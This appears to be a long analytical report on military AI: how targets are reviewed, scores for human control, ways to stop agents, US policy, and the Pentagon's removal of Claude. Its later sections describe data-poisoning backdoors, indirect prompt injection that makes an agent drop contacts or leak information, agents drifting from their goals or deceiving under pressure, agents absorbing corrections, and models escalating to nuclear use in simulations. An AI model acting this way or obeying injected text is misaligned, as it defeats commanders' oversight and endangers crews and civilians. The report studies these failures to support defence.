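But reviewers can work in parallel. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets a day takes 10,000 minutes. Since a day has 1,440 minutes, about seven people reviewing at once could do the work. Covering three eight-hour shifts would take 21 people, which a large headquarters can surely find. The average number of strikes therefore does not rule out careful review.

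Bursts are harder to handle than a steady flow. Seven reviewers can check 42 targets an hour, and 1,000 a day is almost 42 an hour, so they would have time for only one extra target every three hours. If 200 targets arrived in a single hour, the seven would need nearly five hours to check them, and the headquarters would need about 33 reviewers to check them within that hour. A five-hour wait may not matter for a bunker, but a mobile missile launcher will probably have moved by then. Commanders will therefore be tempted to shorten the review of mobile targets, whose surroundings may also have changed.

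Review also catches fewer errors if the reviewers all depend on the same evidence. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 entries are wrong and each target goes to two reviewers, each of whom catches 90 percent of errors. If they use independent sources, both miss only one wrong target in 100, so on average fewer than one of the 50 gets through. If both consult the same outdated database, the second may miss the same five errors as the first, and adding a third reviewer who uses that database would not help.

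The staff's workload also depends on how many of the targets planners had prepared before the war, which CSIS does not report. Armed forces often prepare lists of fixed targets years in advance. If 900 of the 1,000 came from such a list, the staff had to develop only 100 new ones that day, or about one every 14 minutes. They could have reviewed the other 900 before the war, but somebody would still have needed to check that old entries were up to date. Whether anyone did so is one of the open questions about the school at Minab.

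Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets within weeks. Even if American forces struck them all in four weeks, the average would be about 460 a day, less than half the rate of the first day. But later targets were probably more likely to be new, and so to have had less preparation. He also said the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". A ten-minute review can't fit into a process that takes seconds, so either he was timing only part of the process or people reviewed some targets much more quickly.

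Reviewers who check targets one at a time also don't assess the total destruction. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back only because they could not find or strike everything. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that AI weakens this restraint. In their example, a human process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day. Even if every reviewer applied the law correctly, the destruction could grow enormously. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without AI.

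### What happens to the time that software saves

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", Military Times reported. She doubted that one person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in quickly enough. She said AI had shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

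The hearing opened with the case of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader who had evidence that no database held. In Kirkuk in 2004, he came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding.

The Pentagon argues that software gives people more room for judgement. Stanley said Maven's engineers had studied how staffs worked so they could build tools that "amplify human judgment". CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting without making judgement worse. It infers this from the software's design, which lets people check the AI's labels, and offers no measurements. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that, in a perfect world, users could spend more time on matters such as compliance with the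 law of war, but warns that people sometimes rely on AI too much. David Deptula, who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether AI supports the process of striking targets or controls it.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on what commanders do with the time they save. Suppose an analyst handles five targets in a ten-hour shift and, as in Cukor's estimate, spends 97 percent of the time gathering data. That leaves less than four minutes to think about each target. If software cuts the gathering time by nine-tenths, the analyst can either think about each of the five targets for about 108 minutes, or keep thinking for under four minutes per target and get through 39. A commander under pressure to strike quickly has good reason to prefer the second option.

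In the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, the gain was a much smaller targeting staff. To find out what happened in Iran, the Pentagon could compare the minutes spent on each target before and after it introduced Maven, measure the share of recommendations people rejected, and count the approved targets that turned out to be wrong. At the hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked to what extent the Pentagon was even collecting data on the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

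He also pointed out that commanders set some of the most important limits, such as how much civilian harm is acceptable, before any operator sees a target. Israel's use of Lavender, an AI system that suggested suspected fighters as targets in Gaza, may be an example. According to early reports, officers had only seconds to decide on each person. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, requiring a higher level of confidence would have helped more than giving each officer more time.

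### A proposed score for human control

If the presence of a person does not establish control, measuring control directly would be useful. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a Control Quality Score that a commander could watch during a mission. The score combines six measures, each converted to a number between 0 and 1.

| Measure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Interpretation | Whether the agent takes instructions as the operator meant them |
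| Correction | How much of an ordered change in behaviour actually happens |
| Belief | The largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in a key judgement |
| Irreversible actions | How much of a preset allowance the agent has left |
| Synchronisation | How recently the operator confirmed what the agent was doing |
| Group behaviour | The share of agents that respond and behave consistently |

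The score is the lowest of the six numbers, so one bad result lowers it even if the other five are good. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, operators check more often, and below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, the agents need permission for each action, and below 0.2, they switch to a preset safe behaviour. Software outside the agents enforces these limits.

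Sahoo illustrates the idea with eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing. They start with a score of 0.92. An enemy feeds them false sensor data, three of them infer a target that the operator has not accepted, and the score falls to 0.64. The commander tells them to ignore the target. One drone acknowledges the order but makes only 40 percent of the ordered change, and the score falls to 0.58, which triggers restrictions on the whole group. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs, and the score recovers.

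The scenario is invented, and Sahoo reports no test on real drones or operators. The scores also depend heavily on unsettled choices about how to calculate them. Sahoo divides the drone's 40 percent compliance by a target of 60 percent, which gives a correction score of 0.67. Elsewhere in the scenario, Sahoo uses the compliance figures without dividing them by a target. That method would have given the drone a score of 0.40, on the border of the next and much stricter level.

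Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need to be calibrated against real performance and that researchers must study the extra work they create for operators. An enemy could also deliberately lower the score, causing the software to restrict agents that were working properly.

The belief measure is also weak because it compares the agent's beliefs with those of an operator who may have no other source of information. If the agent labels a minelayer "probable fishing vessel" on the map and the watch officer accepts the label, the two agree completely, and their shared mistake does not lower the score.

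## How a system can be stopped, and what stopping costs

If the watch officer doubts the naval agent's map, he can discard one label in a second, ask someone to cut the power to the ship's servers, or choose from several options in between. The broader options stop more of what the agent is doing, but also take away things the crew needs.

### Seven ways to stop the naval agent

The times in this table are rough estimates, because navies do not publish such figures.

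| Action | Who can do it | How fast | What keeps running | What else it disables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject an output | Watch officer | Seconds | The agent, and any software that has already copied the label | Nothing |
| Cancel a task | Watch officer or administrator | Seconds to minutes | The agent's other tasks, and requests it has already sent | Only that task |
| Revoke credentials | Administrator of the sign-in service | Minutes, or until temporary passes expire | The model, without access to data or tools | Anyone who shares the account |
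| Stop the model service | Administrator of the servers, or the cloud company | Minutes | The map and other ordinary software | Every application that uses the model |
| Restore an earlier version | Administrator or integrator | Minutes with a tested copy at hand, otherwise days or weeks | False records already on the map | Improvements and security fixes made since |
| Isolate the network | Network defenders, usually with the commander's consent | Minutes | Everything inside, including the agent | Links to shore and to other ships |
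| Cut the power | Anyone beside the servers, with the commander's consent | Seconds, then perhaps hours to restart | Copies on other machines, and orders already sent | Everything on those servers |

Rejecting the label "probable fishing vessel" corrects the officer's own screen, but not a route that other software has already planned around it.

Cancelling a task can leave it half done. If the agent has changed 120 of 200 records when the officer cancels, the map mixes old entries with new ones. Engineers can prevent this by having the database hold the changes until the task is complete and discard them if anyone cancels it.

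Revoking credentials is often the best emergency stop, because an agent that can't reach data or tools can do little except produce text. But revocation may not take effect immediately. Many databases check only a credential's digital signature and expiry time, so they will accept a one-hour credential for up to an hour after an administrator revokes it. A database that checks every credential with the sign-in service can reject revoked ones immediately, but nobody can use that database when the sign-in service fails.

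When an administrator stops the model service, every function built on the model stops too, including those whose users may not know that a model is involved. A map that has stopped updating can look the same as a map of a quiet sea, so the display should show when the agent last checked each contact. Administrators also have to make sure the service stays off, because the software that keeps services running often restarts any process that ends unexpectedly.

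Restoring an earlier version helps if a new version caused the fault. If the fault came from the agent's memory, administrators must also restore an earlier copy of the memory. The map is a separate problem. Rolling it back to Monday would remove the false fishing vessel, but also every correct contact the crew has added since.

Isolating the network cuts off an outsider who may be manipulating the agent, and it keeps the agent's mistakes from spreading to other ships. But the agent keeps changing the map aboard, and the crew loses the allied reports they would want to use to check it. Isolating a single application does less damage. The Army's monitoring tools automatically quarantined one during the tests of NGC2.

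Cutting the power is the most reliable but crudest way to stop a system. It also stops software that contains no AI, and it erases any data in the servers' working memory not yet saved to the log, which may include evidence of what went wrong. The officer may be able to reach the switch but have to wake the captain for permission to use it.

### When the order cannot reach the machine

All seven actions require access to the computer the agent runs on. If that computer is an edge node that has lost its link, only the people beside it have that access.

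Headquarters also has trouble knowing whether an order to stop has worked. Suppose the same faulty agent runs on 40 edge nodes, and each node has a 95 percent chance of being in contact when headquarters sends the order. If the nodes lose contact independently of one another, the chance that all 40 receive the order is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. On average two nodes will miss it, so headquarters needs a list of the nodes that have confirmed the shutdown and has to keep resending the order to the others.

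One remedy is to give the agent a permission that expires unless headquarters renews it. If each permission lasts 24 hours, the agent can run for no more than 24 hours after headquarters decides to stop it, even if no message gets through. But an enemy can also turn off the agent by jamming the link for a day. A longer permission makes jamming less useful but a faulty agent more dangerous. A compromise is to reduce what the agent does when its permission expires, for example by letting it display contacts but not label them.

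Weapons designers face the same conflict, and they have often chosen to let a weapon continue its attack after it loses contact with its operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that can reportedly find and attack targets by itself where jamming blocks radio control. Ukraine's drones in Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, could adjust their flight and detonate after losing their pilots' signal, although the pilots had chosen the targets. These weapons are useful because they keep working when their radio link is jammed, but their own side may then be unable to call them back.

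### When an agent has handed work to others

An agent that delegates is hard to stop even when every link works. Suppose a planning agent gives tasks to four helper agents, and each of those gives tasks to four more. An administrator who stops the planning agent has stopped only one of 21 agents. The other 20 may have their own credentials and queued requests, and some may run on another organisation's servers, where the administrator has no authority.

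Engineers can make the helpers depend on the agent that started them. If each helper's pass is derived from the planning agent's pass, revoking the planning agent's pass can cancel the others. This works only if every database the helpers use checks for cancelled passes. A helper can also check at short intervals that its task is still wanted, and stop if it gets no answer. Because nobody can stop a helper they don't know about, both methods need a record that names every agent in the chain.

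Stopping everything at once is not always safest. If the supply agent stops while the strike agent finishes, the staff may receive a plan for an attack without fuel. Designers therefore need to decide in advance where each task can safely halt and which tasks should finish first. Stopping an agent also can't undo some results, so if a ship has already sailed on the agent's advice, only another order to the ship will help.

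### What American policy requires

The main American rule on control of autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires the controls to give operators "clear procedures" to "activate and deactivate system functions". It also requires tests to show that a weapon will complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. A weapon that has lost its link to the operator can't get that input, so its only option is to end the attack.

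The directive also repeats five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. Under the "governable" principle, the Pentagon promises to build AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and promises "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

An engineer could satisfy that wording in many ways. The principle sets no time limit and does not specify who must be able to deactivate the system or what should happen to tasks already under way. It also depends on someone noticing the unintended behaviour, which nobody did in the minelayer case.

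The directive's requirements don't cover most of the software in a command system. They exclude cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. They therefore don't apply to the naval map agent or to Army Cyber Command's agents, including the planned one that would work inside enemy networks with little human oversight.

Maven is harder to classify. It releases no weapon by itself, but users order strikes through it, so a lawyer could argue that it is part of a weapon system. It is also unclear, according to Just Security, how AI agents that plan operations and recommend courses of action would be classified. The governable principle covers more than the directive because the Pentagon adopted it for its AI generally, but testers can check much less against a principle than against a detailed rule.

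On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue an updated directive on autonomous weapons and called for a review every year after that, according to MeriTalk. No updated directive appears to have become public by late November, after the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 directive is probably still in force.

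The memorandum also ordered a separate policy, again within 90 days, on the use of AI in national security systems. That legal category includes computers used for military command and control, so the new policy could cover software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the aim as AI that is "robust, steerable, controllable".

The memorandum is clearer about who may stop a system. It makes the military chain of command accountable for AI rather than an outside regulator, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains. It also requires suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling a system that troops depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*.

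### The 2023 Political Declaration

The closest international equivalent is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, including Britain's, but China and Russia have not. Under its safeguards, which closely follow the governable principle, states should be able to detect unintended consequences and respond, for instance by disengaging or deactivating a system that misbehaves.

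The declaration covers military AI in general, including map agents and planning assistants as well as drones, so it is broader than Directive 3000.09. But it is not legally binding, and it creates no inspectors to check whether a government can switch its systems off. The directive has more force inside the Pentagon, where officials can refuse to approve a weapon that doesn't comply.

The declaration leaves a gap for allies, because a government that has endorsed it may run software bought from another country, or only receive its output. The Norwegian frigate's crew can't deactivate the agent that draws the American map, though they can ignore the map.

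### Removing Claude from Pentagon systems

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best public evidence of what it takes to stop using an AI component. The withdrawal was planned and followed a contract dispute rather than a malfunction. Officials could set the pace, but the work still took more than seven months.

Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that on 27 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that the order extended to systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Davies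 alone could grant exemptions, and only where no viable alternative existed.

Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August and Davies's 180 days on 2 September. On 2 April, Davies issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The new memo no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", perhaps because Judge Lin had suspended the government's measures a week earlier.

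Orders also took time to travel down the hierarchy. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own instruction, which was less than a page long. On 9 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory formally notified its contractors and asked them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August. That was hard for some contractors because software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application it bought sends requests to Claude.

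Removing one model and installing another was simple, a source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but the surrounding work was slow. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software, a source said in Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). The replacement also needed security approval, and users had to learn how it behaved. Stanley said in March that even starting to move off the products in use against Iran would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months* reported that some users thought the full replacement could take that long.

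Some staff went back to searching large data sets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel, a task Claude had done before, according to an official cited in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). The official called the change wasteful. Another senior official said developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code but should not have relied on a single tool.

Switching models can also cause new mistakes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people rely on automation, told Scientific American that users had learned from experience which of Claude's answers to double-check. The power users who knew Claude best had the most to relearn. After a switch, users may keep checking for Claude's errors and miss the ones the new model makes.

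Accounts of how the removal ended conflict. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and still in use in the last days of September, including in operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if Maven's main functions had moved while some users could still choose Claude. Michael had an interest in showing a smooth transition, and most of the BBC's sources were anonymous.

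On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". That was 220 days after Hegseth's announcement, well short of the 18 months some users had feared.

Michael's wording on CNBC in November was narrower. According to Freedom Bunker, he ruled out only war activities, supply-chain work and "those things that they refuse to do". This leaves room for other uses. In June the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and the presidential memorandum made an exception for it, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026). It is not publicly known whether the agency stopped in October.

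The quality of the replacements is also uncertain. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He gave no error rates, and a faster model is not necessarily more accurate. The lawsuit could still reopen the matter, but *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warned that contractors relying on Claude for government work still face legal risk unless Anthropic wins.

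An emergency stop would have been much quicker. Kahn described Claude as a layer on top of existing software, more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, with no connection to weapons. An administrator could have switched it off in minutes and left Maven's map and image recognition running. Analysts would then have had to read the intelligence reports themselves. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day during the campaign. Stopping all of Maven would have been far more disruptive. A targeting cell of 20 people who have been doing the work of 2,000 no longer has enough staff to go back to the old method.

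### When stopping is worth the cost

The Pentagon called Claude an unacceptable risk but kept using it in a war. Those actions are easier to reconcile if going without Claude would have caused serious enough problems.

The decision can be put in a formula. Let *p* be the chance that the system has a serious malfunction, *L* the loss if it has one and keeps running, and *C* the cost of going without the system. If stopping fully prevents the harm, the commander should stop it when

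*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose *L* is 100, measured on the same scale as *C*. If *C*, the harm from going without the system, is 10, the commander should stop the system once the chance of a malfunction exceeds 10 percent. If *C* is 40, the threshold rises to 40 percent. A commander who depends heavily on an agent therefore has good reason to keep running it even if it will fail one time in three.

| Chance of malfunction | Expected loss if it runs | Best choice if *C* is 40 | Best choice if *C* is 10 |
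|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | Keep running | Keep running |
| 25% | 25 | Keep running | Stop |
| 50% | 50 | Stop | Stop |

Stopping rarely prevents all the harm, because false labels stay on the map and helpers may keep running. If stopping prevents only half the harm, its expected benefit halves, so the threshold doubles to 20 percent when *C* is 10 and 80 percent when *C* is 40.

The same reasoning helps in choosing between a narrow stop and a broad one. Suppose cancelling one task costs 2 and prevents 60 percent of the harm, while stopping the whole model service costs 40 and prevents all of it. Cancelling the task is worthwhile once *p* is above about 3 percent, but stopping the service is better only when *p* is above 95 percent. If the crew could manage without the service, so that stopping it cost only 10, the second threshold would fall to 20 percent.

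A commander will seldom know *p*. In the earlier example of automated monitoring, only about one alert in 670 was real. If an alert is the only evidence, *p* is about 0.15 percent and the expected loss is 0.15. That justifies pausing one task for a minute to look, but not shutting down the service. A second piece of evidence, such as a helicopter crew's report that the fishing vessel is laying mines, greatly increases both *p* and the expected loss.

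The people who decide whether to stop the agent may also bear only part of the loss. An officer who stops it has to explain at once why the staff has no map. If he leaves it running, the harm may fall on an allied ship or on civilians, perhaps weeks later, and it's possible that nobody will trace it to the agent. He may then act as if *L* were 20 instead of 100. With *C* at 10, he would wait until the chance of a malfunction passed 50 percent before stopping the agent.

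### Lowering the cost with a rehearsed fallback

Commanders can do little about *L* in a crisis, but they can reduce *C* beforehand by preparing a fallback, such as an older system, another model or a manual procedure.

For the naval agent, the fallback might be two sailors who plot contacts from the radar and radio reports. Suppose each hour without a reliable map adds a loss of about 7 on the same scale. A crew that has never practised needs six hours to build a usable map, so *C* is about 40. A crew that practises every week needs an hour and a half, so *C* is about 10. If the chance of a malfunction is 25 percent, keeping the agent running has an expected loss of 25, so the first crew should keep it running and the second should stop it.

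If the chance of a malfunction had been 5 percent, both crews would have left the agent on, so rehearsal would not have helped the second crew. Fallbacks are therefore easy to neglect, because practice looks like a waste of time as long as the agent seems reliable. Without practice, the skills fade, as they did among the officers who controlled Patriot fire.

Turning the agent off for one eight-hour watch a week would take up about 5 percent of the ship's time. It would show how long the crew needs and which records they can't read without the agent. It would also produce a map made by people to compare with the agent's. The captain would have to choose the watch carefully, because a rehearsal in a minefield could cause the accident it is meant to prevent.

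The Pentagon responded to the Claude dispute by using several suppliers. Michael told Fortune (2026) that he had feared a refusal or failure during an operation, with the Pentagon "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". He has since called reliance on one model a mistake regardless of who was right in the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind its competitors.

A second model lowers *C* only if it is ready to take over. Administrators need to have installed it on the same network with security approval, and testers need to have run the existing assistants and functions on it. They have to repeat those tests whenever either model changes. This work adds expense, and an office with few testers may list three models but have tested only one.

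Having several models also doesn't help if the fault lies outside the models. If a database contains a false record, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini would all receive it. If Maven reaches all of them through Palantir's platform, a failure of that platform would cut off every model. The fallback then has to be another integrator's software or a manual procedure, and a targeting cell of 20 people would need to know beforehand which targets it could still handle by hand.

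## What could go wrong when monitoring is incomplete

A rehearsed fallback helps only if someone realises it is time to use it. People supervise a command system through logs, samples, alarms and on-screen outputs, each of which shows only part of what the system does. An error in the unseen part can last for weeks, and it may arise without enemy action or a faulty component.

### A loss with no broken part

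Engineers in safety-critical industries use a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. They first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then draw the system as a control loop. A *controller*, such as a watch officer, sends orders to a process and gets feedback on it. The controller chooses orders based on a mental picture of how the process works. If misleading feedback makes that picture wrong, sensible orders can lead to an accident.

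*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to systems that contain AI. In its invented example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag any plan for a bombing. Human supervisors check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the flags with warnings from other sources. They can change the agent's instructions, make it more sensitive to certain words, or take it out of service.

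STPA looks for four ways in which a controller's action, or lack of action, can be unsafe.

| Unsafe action | In the agency's case |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | Nobody corrects or withdraws an agent that is missing plots |
| Taken when not needed | An unnecessary update causes errors in other cases |
| Taken at the wrong time | Supervisors withdraw the agent too late |
| Kept up for the wrong length of time | Supervisors wrongly decide that the agent is safe and put it back into service |

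Barrett and colleagues warn that suspects may adopt new coded language. Suppose there are 20 plots a month. In the first month, the agent flags 18, and reviewers who read all the other chats find the remaining two, so they record a miss rate of 10 percent. In the second month, half the plotters switch to a new code. The agent flags nine of the ten plots in the old language and none in the new. The reviewers find the one missed plot in the old language, but the coded chats look harmless to them too. They record one miss in ten plots, again 10 percent, but the true miss rate is now 11 in 20, or 55 percent.

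The feedback is wrong because the reviewers miss the same things as the agent, even though the agent is working as its developers trained it to, the reviewers have read everything, and the arithmetic is correct. The fall from 20 known plots to ten might even look like good news. Warnings from other sources could reveal what was missed, though perhaps only after an attack.

A correction can also make things worse. In another of the paper's scenarios, the agent finds patterns that indicate a plot better than the words its supervisors chose. The supervisors notice that it is ignoring some of those words and force it to use them again.

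The watch officer overseeing the naval agent has even poorer feedback, because most of what he knows about the agent comes from the map it draws. After an accident, investigators looking for a broken part might find that the radar, the database and the satellite link were all working properly.

STPA identifies ways a loss could happen but does not estimate how likely each one is. Barrett and colleagues also limited their analysis to a single loop with human controllers, leaving out interactions between several agents.

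### How good the evidence is for each failure

Other failures begin with an enemy, a hidden flaw or a badly set permission. The public evidence for them varies widely, and very little of it comes from military AI.

| Failure | In military use | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a model before delivery | No known public case | Shown in experiments |
| False incoming data | Observed, mostly against people and older sensors | Observed |
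| Hostile instructions in incoming data | No known public case | Shown in experiments |
| Drifting memory or aims | No known public case | Shown in experiments |
| Exceeding authority | One disputed report | Observed |
| Errors passed between agents | No known public case | Shown in experiments |
| Running on against operators' wishes | Conjectured | Outside the scope of the experiments described here |

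Armed forces keep many of their failures secret, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

### A model tampered with before delivery

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can try to create one by *data poisoning*, which means planting documents in the model's training data. The supplier then trains the model and signs the file, and military staff carry it across the air gap. The signature is genuine, but it only proves who sent the model. The naval agent could pass its tests and work well for months, then mislabel any ship whose broadcast name contained the trigger.

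Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned material this takes. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion *parameters* (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

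The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1 percent would have been about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training text.

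The result makes poisoning look much more practical, but gibberish is easy to notice and of little use to an enemy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor. They also tested poisoning during *fine-tuning*, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a task. The poisoned examples taught a model to obey harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

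The fine-tuning result may matter more to armed forces because the Pentagon plans to adapt models at regional centres to local equipment and dialects, using much smaller and more specialised collections of text. Such collections are easier to check by hand, but an insider can also add documents to them more easily. None of the experiments used a military model or classified data, and the models trained from scratch were small by commercial standards.

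One sign of a backdoor is an answer that changes sharply when a tester adds or removes a detail that should not matter, but the tester has to try the right detail. In the German-switching experiment, phrases that looked similar to the trigger generally failed to set off the backdoor, so a tester who tried one would have learned very little.

### False data and hostile instructions

An enemy who cannot reach the model may still influence the data it receives. Armed forces have long used decoys. In 1999, for example, Serbian forces drew NATO bombs onto dummy tanks. A false sensor reading can mislead an AI agent much as it misleads a person. In both cases, the deception shows when the reading conflicts with an independent source, such as when radar shows a track where a helicopter crew sees empty water.

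Language models are also vulnerable because they receive both instructions and information as text, and they may treat a sentence in a retrieved document as an instruction. Researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. Richard and colleagues cite experiments by Greshake and colleagues (2023) in which hostile text in outside material changed how civilian applications behaved.

Text written to manipulate an AI agent might enter a command system in a captured document, an allied report or a message from a ship. The agent's search tool retrieves the text and adds it to the model's input, next to the watch officer's instructions. Ordinary input checks will pass it if it has the right format and length. The agent might then leave a contact off the map or send information to the wrong recipient, using only permissions it already has.

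A hostile document can mislead an agent without containing an order. Sahoo describes a case in which planted information changes how an agent interprets a commander's genuine order. An agent told to "protect the convoy" might read false reports of mines and send the convoy along the route where the enemy is waiting. An investigator who checked only whether the order was authentic would find nothing wrong.

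To find an attack hidden in an outside document, investigators would need a step-by-step record of what the agent read and did. A change of course right after the agent reads such a document is suspicious, especially if the operator's task did not call for it. If investigators replay the task without the document and the agent no longer changes course, the document probably caused the change.

### Memory and aims that drift

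An agent on a long task breaks a broad goal into smaller ones and stores its conclusions as it works. Either process can lead it away from what its commander wanted. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which agents gradually departed from their assigned goals during long tasks or under pressure from their surroundings. They also cite a study in which many leading models broke rules or took deceptive steps when researchers pressured them to achieve a result, and newer models were not reliably safer.

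An agent's drift from its assigned goal is hard to distinguish from good judgement. Suppose a commander tells a planning agent to watch a bridge until a convoy has crossed. An hour later, the agent moves the drones to a nearby hill. It may have received new intelligence about an ambush there, or it may have begun to treat the hill as the objective. The order to the drone units is the same in both cases, and each unit adjusts its work to follow it.

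An agent may accept a correction but adjust the rest of its plan so that its behaviour hardly changes, a possible failure that Sahoo calls *correction absorption*. He proposes checking for it with *control probes*, which are small, harmless corrections that look like routine orders. Suppose a commander tells an agent to move 20 percent of its drone time to another road, and it moves only 2 percent. The commander learns that only a tenth of the correction took effect, before anything important depends on it. Like Sahoo's Control Quality Score, the idea is untested.

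### Advice in simulated nuclear crises

A model's recommendations can also change without drift over time, because it may respond differently to a deadline or a few extra words. Two studies in 2026 tested this in nuclear crisis scenarios, using models with no connection to real weapons.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the country being advised, and sometimes adding sentences that increased the pressure, produced 9,514 prompts, each given to every model five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

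Fewer than 2 percent of each model's answers were for nuclear use, but 8 to 22 percent were for nuclear threats, depending on the model. Answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent, some of a model's runs produced a nuclear option and others a non-nuclear one. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce such different advice.

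The country a model was advising affected its answers more than the added pressure did. Averaged over the models, 31 percent of answers involved nuclear threats or use when the model was advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when it was advising the United States. The sentences added to create pressure raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be reasonable, since their real nuclear policies differ.

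Google's Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the escalation scenarios, but it also selected nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found far more escalation in a different kind of test. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

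At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose to give in or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained and won none of its games when there was no deadline, but it escalated much further and won 75 percent when there was one. Testing it only without a deadline would have badly understated how far it could escalate.

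The simulation included random accidents that sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of attack, and an accident escalated it to all-out war. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

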